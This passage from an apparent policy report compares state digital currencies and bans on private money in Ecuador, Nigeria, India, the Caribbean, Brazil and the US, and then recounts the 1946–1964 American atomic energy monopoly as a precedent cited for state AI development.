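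There is some direct evidence of distrust. In July 2016 El Comercio polled 2,912 of its readers, and 86.3 per cent said they would not open an electronic money account. Ecuador Times' *86.3% does not want an account for electronic money* (2016) reports that 70.5 per cent objected to the central bank running the system. Readers chose whether to take part, so the poll can't show how common this view was nationally. Gerard also cites press reports from rural areas where people trusted their local cooperative but not the central bank.

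Arauz, Garratt and Ramos blame the banks' resistance and the central bank's poor distribution. Users had too few places to deposit cash, and some of those had queues. Thousands of small shops and street sellers already took cash for phone credit, and a handful of wholesalers supplied them all. The central bank could have reached these sellers through the wholesalers, as its 2011 plan intended, but it signed up agents one by one instead. Any user could also act as an informal agent by taking a neighbour's cash and sending electronic dollars in return, but the central bank never advertised this.

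Arauz has a stake in how the scheme is judged. Fortune (2022) reports that he helped design the state system in 2009, and he narrowly lost the 2021 presidential election. Blaming the banks and the way officials ran the scheme reflects better on its designers than blaming the idea. Still, Artola, who worked for the government that closed it, also acknowledged that the banks' opposition had contributed.

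The banks' replacement, a phone wallet called Bimo, is a partial test of these explanations. The banks promised it for April 2018 but did not launch it until late 2019. By May 2020 it had 89,000 accounts, but 96 per cent were linked to existing bank accounts, so it had brought in fewer than 4,000 new customers. If distrust of the state had been the only obstacle, a wallet run by the trusted private banks should have done much better.

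The comparison is imperfect because Bimo was only about half a year old and had already gained nearly twice as many accounts as Dinero Electrónico had in its first eight months. It also required a smartphone and limited each payment to $50. Bank payment apps later became popular, and Banco Pichincha's Deuna had millions of users by the mid-2020s. But Bimo's slow start makes it unlikely that state ownership alone caused Dinero Electrónico to fail. Cash was familiar and accepted everywhere, and neither the central bank nor the banks at first gave people much reason to stop using it.

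The monopoly did harm that the usage figures don't measure. For much of the time between Mony's appearance in 2010 and Bimo's in 2019, the law barred private companies from trying to offer something better than a state service that hardly anyone used.

### Nigeria's order to the banks

On 5 February 2021, Nigeria's central bank tried to stop cryptocurrency trading by ordering banks to identify customers who dealt in cryptocurrency or ran exchanges, and to close their accounts immediately. It cited money laundering, terrorist financing and the risk of losses to the public. Owning cryptocurrency remained legal, and a deputy governor said some weeks later that the order applied only to the banking system. The securities regulator, which had announced in 2020 that it would regulate cryptocurrency, paused those plans.

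The order did not reduce demand for cryptocurrency. The naira was losing value, prices were rising by more than 15 per cent a year, and people often could not buy dollars at the official exchange rate. Cryptocurrency, especially dollar stablecoins, let them save in dollars or pay foreign suppliers.

Exchanges lost the bank accounts they had used to take customers' naira, so trading moved to peer-to-peer platforms. As with the Chinese dealers, the platform holds the coins in escrow until the buyer has paid. The naira go from one ordinary bank account to another, so the bank sees only a payment between two people. Traders warned each other not to mention crypto in the payment description.

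Nigeria's central bank enforced its order by fining several banks in 2022, including Access Bank, which had to pay 500 million naira (about $1.2 million). But a bank could not easily tell a payment for bitcoin from one for a used car.

Chainalysis estimated that Nigerians received $2.4 billion in cryptocurrency in May 2021, compared with $684 million in December 2020, before the order. The price of bitcoin roughly doubled between those months, which explains much but not all of the increase. The company's estimate for the year to June 2023, throughout which the order was in force, was $56.7 billion. These figures are as uncertain as the company's figures for China, but even if they are much too high, they show that the order failed to stop the trade.

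Other claims about Nigeria are harder to believe. Dowd repeats a claim that more than half the population has used cryptocurrency, but also reports that the median age is 17 and that 55 per cent of Nigerians have no bank account.

### The eNaira

The central bank launched the eNaira on 25 October 2021, eight months after its order to the banks. It had been studying the idea since 2017, so the project did not begin as a response to the order. *Nigeria's eNaira, One Year After* (Ree, 2023), an International Monetary Fund working paper, lists three official aims: to reach the 38 million adults without bank accounts, to make it cheaper for Nigerians abroad to send money home, and to make more of the informal economy visible to the tax authorities.

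The eNaira had a two-tier system like China's, and like the original digital yuan it paid no interest. People who supplied only a phone number could hold up to 120,000 naira and spend 20,000 a day, while those who proved their identity and address could hold up to 5 million. The system used a blockchain, but the central bank owned every computer on the network, so Ree considers it very similar to an ordinary central database.

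At first only people with bank accounts could open an eNaira wallet. These Nigerians needed it least, since they already had debit cards and banking apps that more shops accepted. The central bank opened the eNaira to anyone with a mobile phone in August 2022.

Wallet downloads began quickly and then slowed. The first 500,000 took 25 days, the next 100,000 took 63 days, and the 100,000 after that took 143. Ledger Insights' *IMF report explores Nigeria's slow CBDC adoption, future remittance use* reports about 860,000 wallets by November 2022. That was 0.8 per cent of the number of active bank accounts.

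People made about 14,000 eNaira transactions in an average week. Ree compared this with the number of wallets and concluded that 98.5 per cent of them were idle in any given week. Some news reports made the much stronger claim that 98.5 per cent of wallets had never been used. A wallet used once a month would count as idle in three weeks out of four.

Even so, use was very low. Ree counts about 802,000 transactions since the launch, fewer than one per wallet. If each transaction had one payer, at most 401,000 wallets, or 47 per cent, could have made two or more payments.

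Ree explains the slow start with a model of network effects. Money is more useful when more people accept it, so demand for eNaira next month depends on how many people use it now. Once the number of users passes a certain threshold, each new user attracts others and the network grows by itself. Below that threshold, some users find too few places to spend eNaira and give up, which makes it less useful to the rest, and the network shrinks. A government that starts below the threshold therefore needs a large push to get past it.

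Restricting cryptocurrency could not push people to use the eNaira because, as in China, few people used cryptocurrency for everyday purchases. In shops, the eNaira competed with cash, bank cards and private mobile-money services, which all remained legal. The eNaira also could not replace cryptocurrency as a way of saving, because it lost value as fast as the paper naira.

The plan to attract money from abroad failed because eNaira transfers would have used the official exchange rate. Street dealers paid far more naira for a dollar, so a family would have received less by choosing the state's system.

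### The cash shortage of 2023

In early 2023 the Nigerian government made cash, the country's most widely used form of money, scarce. The central bank had announced in October 2022 that it would redesign the three largest banknotes and that the old ones would soon stop being legal tender. Nigerians handed in their old notes, but the central bank had not printed enough new ones. Currency in circulation fell from about 3.3 trillion naira in October to about 1 trillion in February. People queued for hours at cash machines, and riots broke out in several cities.

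It pushed people towards electronic money far more strongly than the order against cryptocurrency had, and the eNaira did benefit. The central bank reported in March 2023 that the number of eNaira wallets had reached 13 million. But private phone-money companies such as OPay and PalmPay were better prepared, with agents in most neighbourhoods and apps people already knew, and they gained many customers too.

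The Supreme Court ruled on 3 March that the old notes would remain valid until the end of the year, and cash became available again. A year later, in March 2024, about 14 billion eNaira were in circulation, equal to 0.36 per cent of Nigeria's currency. The 13 million wallets held an average of about 1,100 naira each, or less than a dollar. The severe cash shortage had not led people to keep much money in eNaira once they could get notes again.

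### How Nigeria withdrew the order

Bola Tinubu became president in May 2023 and suspended the central bank's governor, Godwin Emefiele, who had issued the order and launched the eNaira. On 22 December, under a new governor, Olayemi Cardoso, the central bank allowed banks to open accounts for cryptocurrency firms licensed by the securities regulator. Banks still could not trade cryptocurrency themselves.

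The central bank explained that other countries were choosing to regulate such firms, and it cited international anti-money-laundering standards, which call for countries to license or register them. The 2021 order, like China's ban, had made this supervision harder by pushing customers into private deals on foreign platforms.

Relations worsened again in February 2024. As the naira fell sharply, officials accused Binance, the largest foreign cryptocurrency exchange, of helping speculators drive the currency down, and detained two of the company's executives. Cardoso said that $26 billion had passed through Binance's Nigerian business in a year from people the authorities could not adequately identify. Binance stopped handling naira in March.

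Parliament then gave licensing a firmer legal basis through the Investments and Securities Act, which Tinubu signed in March 2025. The Act treats cryptocurrencies as securities and gives the securities regulator authority over the exchanges. By then a group of private companies had issued cNGN, a stablecoin worth one naira. The 2023 decision and the 2025 Act left the eNaira in place as a public option, competing with private digital money that banks and exchanges could now lawfully handle.

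## State digital money without a lasting ban on private money

In China, Ecuador and Nigeria, the government restricted some form of private money, and most people still ignored the state's version. Other countries kept private digital money legal, so they show what happens without the restriction. India, the Bahamas and Jamaica issued CBDCs, Brazil built a public payment system that carries ordinary bank money, and the United States has forbidden its agencies to issue a CBDC.

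### India's order to the banks

India came closest to a ban. On 6 April 2018 the Reserve Bank of India, the country's central bank, gave banks three months to stop serving anyone who dealt in cryptocurrency. It had warned the public about the risks three times since 2013, but it later told the Supreme Court that five million Indians had still been trading a billion rupees' worth (about $14 million) every day.

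As in Nigeria three years later, owning and trading coins remained legal, but exchanges lost their bank accounts and some switched to peer-to-peer trading. The Reserve Bank described this practice to the court in 2019.

An internet industry association and several exchanges sued, and on 4 March 2020 the Supreme Court struck the order down. In *Internet and Mobile Association of India v Reserve Bank of India*, Justice Ramasubramanian (2020) accepted that the Reserve Bank had very wide powers and could act before any harm occurred, but held that the order also had to be proportionate. The judgment quotes a British four-part test of proportionality: the aim must be important, the measure must be rationally connected to it, a less intrusive measure must not be enough, and the benefit must outweigh the damage to people's rights.

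The Reserve Bank lost mainly because it lacked evidence of harm. It was responsible for protecting the banks it regulated, but in more than five years it had not found that dealing with cryptocurrency exchanges had harmed any of them. The judge wanted "at least some semblance of any damage". The Reserve Bank also insisted that it had not banned cryptocurrency, which made it harder to justify cutting off a lawful trade from the banks.

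Milder alternatives mattered less to the court's decision than summaries of the case suggest. The Reserve Bank had not considered any before issuing its order. When the court made it respond in 2019, the bank rejected every safeguard that one exchange had proposed, including electronic identity checks, minimum capital and insurance. The judge declined to examine those answers closely. He gave more weight to the government's indecision. One official committee had backed a bill to regulate exchanges and then, within a year, a bill to ban cryptocurrency.

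*Let's Trade Crypto* (Dewan and Naik, 2020) describes the order as effectively banning trading. The court did not decide whether India's parliament could impose an explicit ban. The judge observed that the second bill would have given the state a monopoly on official digital currency, but parliament had not passed it.

### The bills that would have banned private coins

That second bill, drafted in 2019, was a complete ban-and-build strategy. According to PRS Legislative Research's *The Draft Banning of Cryptocurrency and Regulation of Official Digital Currency Bill*, it would have made mining, holding, selling or using cryptocurrency punishable by up to ten years in prison. Owners would have had 90 days to get rid of their coins. The government, in consultation with the Reserve Bank, could then have made a digital rupee legal tender.

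The maximum sentence was the same as for laundering drug money. The definition of cryptocurrency was so broad that it might have included gift cards and frequent-flyer miles, although the government could have made exemptions.

The Indian government listed a revised bill for two parliamentary sessions in 2021 but never introduced it. JURIST's *India parliament introduces bill to ban private cryptocurrencies* (2021) reported the first listing, for the session that began in January, and ThePrint's *Govt lists bill to 'prohibit' pvt cryptocurrencies, create RBI variant in Parliament* reported the second, for November. The bill would have prohibited "all private cryptocurrencies", with unspecified exceptions to promote the underlying technology. In December a minister told the lower house that officials were still finalising the text for the cabinet, according to Taxmann's *Crypto The New Age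 "Tech Bullion"* (2021).

In the February 2022 budget, India's finance minister announced a digital rupee and, instead of a ban, a 30 per cent tax on cryptocurrency profits. Traders could not deduct their losses. From July 2022, buyers also had to withhold 1 per cent of the price of most trades for the tax authorities, which was a heavy burden on people who traded many times a day.

The Esya Centre, a Delhi think tank, estimated in *Virtual Digital Asset Tax Architecture in India* (2023) that Indian exchanges lost up to 81 per cent of their trading volume in the three and a half months after the 1 per cent rule began, with many customers moving to foreign sites. Cryptocurrency trading was falling worldwide at the time, so the tax does not explain all of the loss. But the tax, which people could avoid by changing websites, seems to have pushed business abroad much as China's closure of its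 exchanges did.

### The digital rupee

The Reserve Bank began its retail pilot in December 2022, more than two years after its order to the banks became void.

The Reserve Bank of India reports that 7.7 billion digital rupees were in circulation at the end of March 2026, which is less than $100 million, or about five rupees per Indian. The total had fallen by 24 per cent from 10.2 billion a year earlier, while the value of banknotes grew by 12 per cent. Digital rupees were worth about 0.02 per cent as much as banknotes.

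Indians widely use digital payments through the Unified Payments Interface (UPI), which lets people send money instantly between bank accounts by phone, usually through private apps such as PhonePe and Google Pay. A bank-owned company set up with the Reserve Bank's backing runs UPI. The Reserve Bank of India's *Payment and Settlement Systems and Information Technology* (2026) reports 241.6 billion UPI payments worth 314 trillion rupees in the year to March 2026, or nearly 86 per cent of all retail payments. At that rate, UPI handled the total value of all digital rupees in existence about every 13 minutes.

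A digital rupee wallet does little for a shopper that UPI doesn't already do, so officials have looked for other uses. Deccan Chronicle's *RBI to push e-rupee via welfare schemes, cross-border payments* describes pilots that paid food subsidies in digital rupees, which the government can program to buy only certain things. Laransh (2026), in *CBDC Digital Rupee*, reports that a deputy governor said the currency was already in live use, although people still called it a pilot.

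One of the welfare schemes went badly. From August 2026, Delhi's government offered poor women 2,500 rupees a month, and they could take 1,000 of it in a digital rupee wallet. Kiffmeister (2026), in *Kiffmeister's #Fintech Daily Digest (20261129)*, relays an Indian Express report that, because of technical and operational problems with the wallets, only 53 women had received money that way after nearly three months. The government had approved 39,274 applications by the end of October, and it paid later batches entirely into bank accounts.

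### The Bahamas and Jamaica

The Bahamas officially welcomed private digital money while issuing its own. In October 2020 it launched the Sand Dollar, the first CBDC available across a whole country. The same year it passed a law to license cryptocurrency exchanges, and it attracted FTX, then one of the world's largest, which collapsed in 2022.

The Central Bank of The Bahamas' *Statement of Assets and Liabilities* (2026) lists $2.82 million in Sand Dollars at the end of July 2026, alongside $690.6 million in notes and $36.8 million in coins. Sand Dollars made up just under 0.4 per cent of the total. The share was almost the same seven months earlier, when the bank recorded $2.76 million.

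The Sand Dollar, the Bahamas' state digital currency, had many wallets but little money in them. Ledger Insights' *Bahamas Sand Dollar CBDC has $2.1m in circulation after 3 years* reports 120,000 wallets, holding an average of about $17 each, in a country of just over 400,000 people. Some of those wallets may belong to tourists. The central bank's governor, John Rolle, later responded with a plan to make every local bank offer its customers access to the currency, according to crypto.news' *Bahamas regulator to require local banks to provide access to CBDC*.

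Jamaica has no comparable ban on cryptocurrency either. Its central bank began rolling out a digital currency, JAM-DEX, in 2022. Jamaica Observer (2026) reports that J$294.7 million (about US$1.8 million) was in issue at the end of July 2026. That is roughly 0.1 per cent of the country's currency stock at the end of 2025, which NCB Capital Markets' *Stock of Jamaican Currency Jumps in 2025, partly due to Melissa* puts at J$322.3 billion.

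JAM-DEX spending is growing quickly from almost nothing. Jamaicans made J$51.7 million of transactions in the first seven months of 2026, compared with J$19.3 million in all of 2025 and about J$3 million in 2024. The 2026 total is roughly one US dollar for each of the about 320,000 subscribers.

ICT Pulse's *The digital dollar deadlock* (2026) describes a stalemate between the central bank and the commercial banks. Only two companies offer JAM-DEX wallets. According to Jamaica Gleaner's *High costs, low demand slow JAM-DEX adoption, says Bankers Association* (2026), the governor criticised the banks for moving slowly, and they replied that connecting to the system was expensive and customers weren't asking for it. Both sides may be right, because JAM-DEX, like the eNaira, has too few users to attract shops and too few shops to attract users.

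The central bank is now trying to break this circle by getting more shops to accept JAM-DEX. It expects about 40 per cent of the country's card terminals to take it by mid-2027. Bank of Jamaica's *Annual Report 2025* also mentions a successful trial in which people used JAM-DEX to pay for tax-office services. But when Hurricane Melissa hit the island in October 2025, the government did not use JAM-DEX to distribute its grants, because both the recipients and the shops would have needed wallets.

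### Brazil made the banks join

Brazil's central bank dealt with the same problem with a mandate. In November 2020 it launched Pix, an instant payment system that it built and operates, and required every bank and payment company with more than 500,000 customer accounts to offer it. Most Brazilians with an account could therefore pay each other through Pix from the first day in the banking app they already had.

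Pix moves ordinary deposits between accounts and is not a CBDC, so banks did not lose funding to the central bank as they could have under the original digital yuan or Ecuador's Dinero Electrónico. They did lose fees, because Pix is free for individuals and replaced transfers that banks had charged for.

By February 2022, 67 per cent of Brazilian adults had sent or received a Pix payment, according to Duarte, Frost and colleagues (2022) in *Central Banks, the Monetary System and Public Payment Infrastructures*, a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements. About 50 million of these users had made no transfer between accounts in the year before Pix launched. In 2024 Brazilians made more than 63 billion Pix payments, or about 300 per person. At that rate, they made as many Pix payments every three weeks as people in China made with the digital yuan in its first six years.

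Convenience and price explain much of this. A payment arrives within seconds at any hour, and the sender needs only the recipient's phone number, email address or tax number, or a QR code. Duarte and colleagues found that Pix cost shops an average of 0.22 per cent of the sale, compared with more than 1 per cent for debit cards and 2.2 per cent for credit cards. The timing also helped, because the government paid emergency aid through digital accounts during the pandemic, which brought millions of people into the banking system just before Pix began.

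Private payment services stayed legal, with one temporary exception. WhatsApp, the messaging app that most Brazilians use, launched payments in June 2020. About a week later, the central bank ordered Visa and Mastercard to suspend the service while it assessed the effects on competition and privacy. It approved transfers between individuals in March 2021, four months after Pix launched. A payment service inside WhatsApp might have become as dominant as WeChat Pay is in China, so Pix's head start may have mattered. But Pix competed with cards, cash and bank apps from the beginning, and it kept growing after WhatsApp payments returned.

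Brazil's central bank both operates Pix and regulates its competitors, which has drawn complaints from abroad. In July 2025 the US government opened a trade investigation into Brazil, partly over whether it unfairly favours payment services developed by its government.

### The United States forbade the state version

American policy on digital money is nearly the opposite of a ban-and-build strategy. On 23 January 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that bars federal agencies from issuing or promoting a central bank digital currency (CBDC), unless the law requires it, and ends any work on one. The order describes CBDCs as a threat to financial stability, privacy and national sovereignty.

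In July 2025 Trump signed the GENIUS Act, which creates a licensing system for private dollar stablecoins. Issuers must hold a dollar of cash, short-term government debt or similar safe assets for every dollar of coins, publish what the reserves contain each month, and pay no interest to holders. The act makes it a crime to issue a payment stablecoin in the United States without permission.

The two policies differ in how easily a future government could undo them. Another president could revoke the executive order prohibiting a CBDC. The House of Representatives narrowly passed a bill in July 2025 to write the prohibition into law, but it also needs to pass the Senate. The GENIUS Act is already law, though Congress delayed its main provisions until 18 January 2027 at the latest to give regulators time to write detailed rules.

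The value of stablecoins in circulation passed $300 billion in late 2025, thousands of times the value of all digital rupees. Almost all of these stablecoins were tied to the dollar. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, never offered a CBDC to the public, so the size of the stablecoin market isn't evidence that Americans would have preferred a private coin to a state one. People also use stablecoins mostly to trade other cryptocurrencies or to hold dollars abroad, and rarely for everyday purchases.

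The Federal Reserve has run an instant payment system, FedNow, since July 2023, and banks can choose whether to join. It carried about 1.5 million payments in 2024, fewer than Pix handles in an average 15 minutes. Voluntary membership only partly explains the low volume, because Americans already had ready access to cards and private payment apps, and a private instant network had been running since 2017.

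### Do cryptocurrency bans reduce use?

Very few studies compare cryptocurrency use in countries with and without bans, partly because the countries most likely to restrict it also tend to be those whose residents have the most reason to want it.

*Crypto, Corruption, and Capital Controls* (Alnasaa and colleagues, 2022), an International Monetary Fund study, used surveys from 55 countries to compare the share of people who said they had owned or used cryptocurrency with features of each country. The share was higher where people perceived more corruption and where the government placed tighter limits on moving money abroad. These are correlations, and the study did not test bans directly. But if governments that limit moving money abroad also ban cryptocurrency, simply comparing countries with and without bans could make bans look useless even when they work.

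Auer and Claessens (2018), in *Regulating Cryptocurrencies*, measured how markets reacted to 151 news events about regulation. News about general bans was among the most damaging to prices, so investors evidently expected bans to matter. But the price of bitcoin is much the same everywhere, so a fall doesn't show whether people in the country concerned stopped using it.

India and Pakistan offer a closer comparison. Their central banks issued very similar orders to banks on the same day in April 2018. India's order ended in March 2020, while Pakistan's stayed in force. Chainalysis estimated that the cryptocurrency market grew by 641 per cent in India and 711 per cent in Pakistan in the year to June 2021. Both markets started small, and bitcoin's price nearly quadrupled over the period. These growth rates can't show whether people would have traded even more without the order, but keeping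 banks away from exchanges did not prevent a boom in Pakistan.

India and Pakistan only cut the business off from the banks, so these findings are compatible with the evidence that China's much broader ban deterred many people.

### Take-up with and without a ban

State digital currencies have captured a tiny share of money whether or not the government restricted cryptocurrency.

| Country | Treatment of private cryptocurrency | CBDC compared with cash | Date |
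|---|---|---|---|
| China | Nearly all business banned | 0.16% | June 2023 |
| Nigeria | Cut off from banks until December 2023 | 0.36% | March 2024 |
| India | Legal and heavily taxed | 0.02% | March 2026 |
| Jamaica | No comparable ban | 0.1% | July 2026 |
| The Bahamas | Legal and licensed | 0.4% | July 2026 |

Countries without a ban have both the highest and the lowest shares. The percentages measure how much money people hold, not how often they spend it, and the central banks do not all define currency in the same way. A ban could also raise take-up somewhat without the effect being visible in a table of only five countries. But evasion of a ban cannot be the general explanation for low take-up, because take-up is just as low in countries without one.

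Pix shows that a state payment product can attract most of a country's population without a lasting ban on its competitors. Brazil's central bank required private companies to distribute Pix, whereas Jamaica's has mostly tried persuasion. This requirement probably made a large difference, but Pix was also free, fast and based on money people already had in the bank. A CBDC that every bank had to offer might still attract few users without those advantages.

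The comparison provides much less evidence about banning close substitutes. UPI, the digital rupee's main rival, remained legal, as did the digital yuan's main rival. Only Ecuador banned private versions of the state's own product, and most people there kept using cash.

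## The American government monopoly on atomic energy, 1946 to 1964

The American Congress reserved atomic energy for the state in 1946, when there was no private industry to close. The government had built the only bombs and owned the plants that made their fuel. In Ecuador, by contrast, private companies had already launched the kind of phone payment that the government banned. Congress let American companies own reactors in 1954 and reactor fuel in 1964.

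People who want the state to take over AI development cite this monopoly more than any other precedent. They often do so by calling for a new Manhattan Project, a reference to the wartime programme that made the first atomic bombs.

### The Manhattan Project

An atomic bomb needs one of two scarce materials. The first is uranium-235, whose atoms split easily enough to sustain an explosive chain reaction. It makes up less than 1 per cent of natural uranium. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which is chemically identical and only about 1 per cent heavier, so separating the two takes enormous plants. The other is plutonium, which forms when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons in a reactor. Workers must then extract it from intensely radioactive fuel.

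The army took charge of the project in 1942, before anyone knew which method would work, and pursued several at once. It built uranium plants at Oak Ridge in Tennessee and plutonium reactors at Hanford in Washington State, while scientists at Los Alamos in New Mexico designed the bombs. The first bomb was tested on 16 July 1945.

Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* puts spending on the project to the end of 1945 at $1.89 billion, or $21.6 billion in 1996 prices. That was about a third of what the United States spent on tanks during the war. Oak Ridge and Hanford, which made the bomb's fuel, took 84 per cent of the money, and Los Alamos, which designed the bomb, took 4 per cent.

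When President Roosevelt approved the Manhattan Project, Vannevar Bush, who directed wartime research, guessed it would cost $400 million. It ended up costing about five times that. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project* points out that secrecy hid the overrun, because only a few politicians knew about the project and their job was to approve more money and keep their colleagues quiet.

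About 125,000 people worked on the project at its peak. Turnover was high, and the National Park Service's *Leaders of the Manhattan Project* counts more than 500,000 employees over five years.

### What the 1946 Act reserved to the state

President Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946, and a five-member civilian Atomic Energy Commission took over from the army on 1 January 1947. Buck (1983) notes in *A History of the Atomic Energy Commission* that the law showed the influence of the Baruch Plan, an American proposal for an international atomic authority that failed to win Soviet support. The law and the plan each assigned development, production and control to a single body.

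The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* made the Commission the owner of all "fissionable material", which included plutonium, enriched uranium (uranium with an increased share of uranium-235) and anything else the Commission added to the list. Existing owners received compensation. Nobody could possess the material without permission, and Americans could not help to produce it abroad. The Commission also had to own every plant that could make enough fissionable material for a bomb within a reasonable time.

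Some private activity remained lawful. Universities and companies could run small research facilities, and the Commission had to supply them with material in amounts too small for a weapon. Private prospectors could mine uranium ore, but they needed a licence to sell it. The Commission could guarantee them a price.

The Atomic Energy Commission could in theory license private uses of atomic energy, but it first had to send Congress a report on each use and wait ninety days. It could not license any use that produced fissionable material as a by-product. Uranium reactors produce plutonium, which is fissionable, as they run, so this rule excluded almost any power station a company might have wanted to build.

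The law also banned patents on inventions useful only for making fissionable material or atomic weapons, and cancelled existing ones, again with compensation. Anyone who made such an invention had to report it to the Commission, usually within 60 days.

The most unusual provision dealt with information. "Restricted data" meant all data about making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or using that material to generate power, except what the Commission chose to release. Lawyers call this data "born secret" because it is secret from the moment it exists, whereas a government document ordinarily becomes secret when an official stamps it. On a literal reading, a physicist who worked out a bomb design at home, without seeing any government files, would have created restricted data.

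Disclosure was a crime only if the person intended to harm the United States or help a foreign country, or had reason to believe that the data would be used that way. A court could impose the maximum penalty, death, only if the person intended to harm the United States and the jury recommended it.

### Companies and universities did much of the work

Congress allowed the Commission to hire private operators for its plants, as the army had done during the war. Buck describes this as the first peacetime use of a system that the government had kept for national emergencies. By the Commission's last years, Union Carbide was running the uranium plants at Oak Ridge, and du Pont was running the reactors at Savannah River in South Carolina. The University of California ran both laboratories that designed bombs, and a subsidiary of the Bell telephone system ran a third, which engineered the rest of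 the weapon.

These contractors worked under close supervision. They had to report on their work, accept frequent inspections and get consent before subcontracting. The FBI investigated each employee who needed access to restricted data. But the Commission itself stayed fairly small, with about 8,300 staff when it closed in 1975.

Under the monopoly, the government owned the plants and held the power to give permission, but private companies employed much of the skilled labour. Forethought's draft AI treaty would use companies in much the same way. The arrangement was easier to set up for atomic energy because no contractor had to give up an existing atomic business.

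### Weapons came first and electricity later

The Commission inherited a tiny arsenal. According to Buck, the United States had nuclear components for 9 bombs in 1946, 13 in 1947 and 50 in 1948. After the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949 and the Korean War began in 1950, the Commission spent $3 billion in three years on new plants. It tested the first thermonuclear device, the forerunner of the hydrogen bomb, in 1952. The American stockpile passed 18,000 weapons in 1960 and peaked at about 31,000 in 1967.

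The Commission was also good at building engines for the navy. The submarine *Nautilus* first sailed under nuclear power in January 1955, less than three years after workers laid its keel.

Civilian electricity took longer. An experimental reactor in Idaho generated a token amount in December 1951, but the first full-scale American plant, at Shippingport in Pennsylvania, did not reach full power until December 1957, eleven years after the Act. The plant used technology from the submarine programme. The Commission owned the reactor, and a local utility, Duquesne Light, operated it.

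Calder Hall, in north-west England, has a better claim to be the world's first full-scale nuclear power plant than Shippingport, which Buck describes that way. Calder Hall began supplying Britain's national grid in August 1956, but it mainly made plutonium for weapons, with electricity as a by-product, whereas Shippingport was built to generate power.

The British atomic programme was also a state monopoly, so Britain's lead, which is sometimes held against the American monopoly, can't show that private companies would have been faster. Britain had expensive coal and wanted more plutonium, while American utilities had plenty of cheap fuel. Military work took most of the Commission's budget for two decades, and the agency first split its money about equally between weapons and peaceful uses in 1966.

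### Why Congress let companies in

By the early 1950s, a few electricity companies wanted to explore nuclear power. At congressional hearings in 1953, industry representatives said they could make progress only if the government relaxed its restrictions on technical data.

Cold War rivalry had been a reason for the monopoly in 1946, but by 1954 it had given Congress an urgent reason to loosen it. Walker and Wellock (2010), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, find that officials saw no immediate need for atomic electricity at home but feared falling behind Britain and, above all, the Soviet Union in developing it. Thomas Murray, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, warned in 1953 that countries in need of electricity would drift towards the Soviet Union if it won the "nuclear power race". Officials also wanted to show that a technology known for destroying cities could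 do some good, as President Eisenhower argued in his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the United Nations in December 1953.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let companies own reactors with a licence and gave them much better access to technical information. The state still owned the fuel and leased it to them. In 1955 the Commission offered to do research for companies that built demonstration plants and to waive their fuel charges for seven years.

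Most utilities held back because nuclear plants would cost far more than coal plants and because they could not rule out a disastrous accident. Five companies or groups of companies had announced plans for nuclear plants by August 1955, which pleased the Commission but not the Democrats on the congressional committee that oversaw it. In 1956 two of those Democrats, Chet Holifield and Albert Gore, proposed that the Commission build six pilot plants itself, but their bill lost narrowly.

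This hesitation is some evidence that the 1946 Act had not held back much private development. If companies had been eager to build reactors, they would have moved quickly when Congress changed the law. The monopoly may still have caused some of the delay, since utilities had spent eight years with little chance to learn about reactors, but the economics were poor for anyone.

The commercial prospects of nuclear power improved in December 1963, when a New Jersey utility ordered a large reactor for Oyster Creek because it expected the plant to compete with fossil fuel without government help. The government also had less reason to keep all the fuel for itself. The military no longer needed as much enriched uranium, so President Johnson cut production by a quarter early in 1964. And as long as the government leased out the fuel, it had to finance the fuel of a growing private industry.

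On 26 August 1964, President Johnson signed a law that allowed private ownership of nuclear fuel and required it for power reactors from mid-1973. The table shows how much of the monopoly remained after each change.

| Activity | From 1946 | From 1954 | From 1964 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making atomic weapons | State, through contractors | State, through contractors | State, through contractors |
| Owning power reactors | State only | Licensed companies too | Licensed companies too |
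| Owning reactor fuel | State only | State only, with leases to companies | Licensed companies too |
| Enriching uranium on a large scale | State-owned plants | State-owned plants | State-owned plants, which also served private customers from 1969 |

After 1964, utilities could own their uranium but still had to pay the government to enrich it. Enrichment was the most important chokepoint. The government did not sell its enrichment business until 1998, and it still has a monopoly on nuclear weapons.

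### The Commission as promoter and regulator

After 1954 the Commission had three jobs: making weapons, promoting nuclear power and protecting the public from its hazards. Walker and Wellock judge that public protection suffered because the Commission put the other two first.

Many officials saw strict rules as a threat to the new industry. Willard Libby, a commissioner, worried in 1955 that nuclear power would be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation". The Commission also had little experience to base its rules on, so it judged each plant separately and let companies start building before they had settled every safety question.

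One of the first applications showed the problem. In January 1956, a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison asked to build a fast breeder reactor, a design that makes more fuel than it uses, on the shore of Lake Erie. The Commission granted the permit despite reservations from its own panel of outside safety experts. Part of the reactor's fuel melted in 1966, but no one was injured.

The Commission tried to separate its roles internally by giving the regulatory staff their own director in 1961 and moving them to offices in another town in 1963. Criticism continued to grow as utilities ordered larger plants. In 1971 a federal appeals court ruled that the Commission was not properly examining the environmental effects of new plants. Long public hearings then exposed disagreements among experts about emergency cooling systems, which stop a reactor from melting when it loses its normal water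 supply.

President Ford signed the law that abolished the Commission on 11 October 1974. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over licensing, and a new energy research agency took over the laboratories, the weapons and the promotion of nuclear power. The research agency became part of the Department of Energy in 1977 (Wellock and Boyle, *Atomic Fission*, 2025).

The energy crisis of 1973 also contributed to the split, and Buck gives it more weight than the conflict of interest. The crisis convinced politicians that a single agency should handle research on every source of energy. The Commission itself had asked that year for a legal separation of its roles.

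The double role also lasted well beyond the monopoly on reactors. A government can go easy on an industry it wants to succeed even if it owns none of it. But state ownership makes the problem harder to fix, because the regulator's own colleagues run the plants.

### Why almost nobody broke the ban

No American company or criminal group is known to have secretly made bomb material during the monopoly.

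The plants were too large to hide. One uranium plant at Oak Ridge cost $512 million, more than a quarter of all Manhattan Project spending through 1945. A secret competitor would have needed a similar plant, a supply of uranium ore and thousands of skilled workers, many of whom already worked for the Commission's contractors.

There was also little to gain from breaking the law in secret. Covert Bitcoin miners in China can sell their coins worldwide, but a covert plutonium maker would have had no lawful customers and very few unlawful ones. Hospitals and universities could get the small amounts they needed from the Commission, and large companies could work on atomic energy as contractors at the government's expense.

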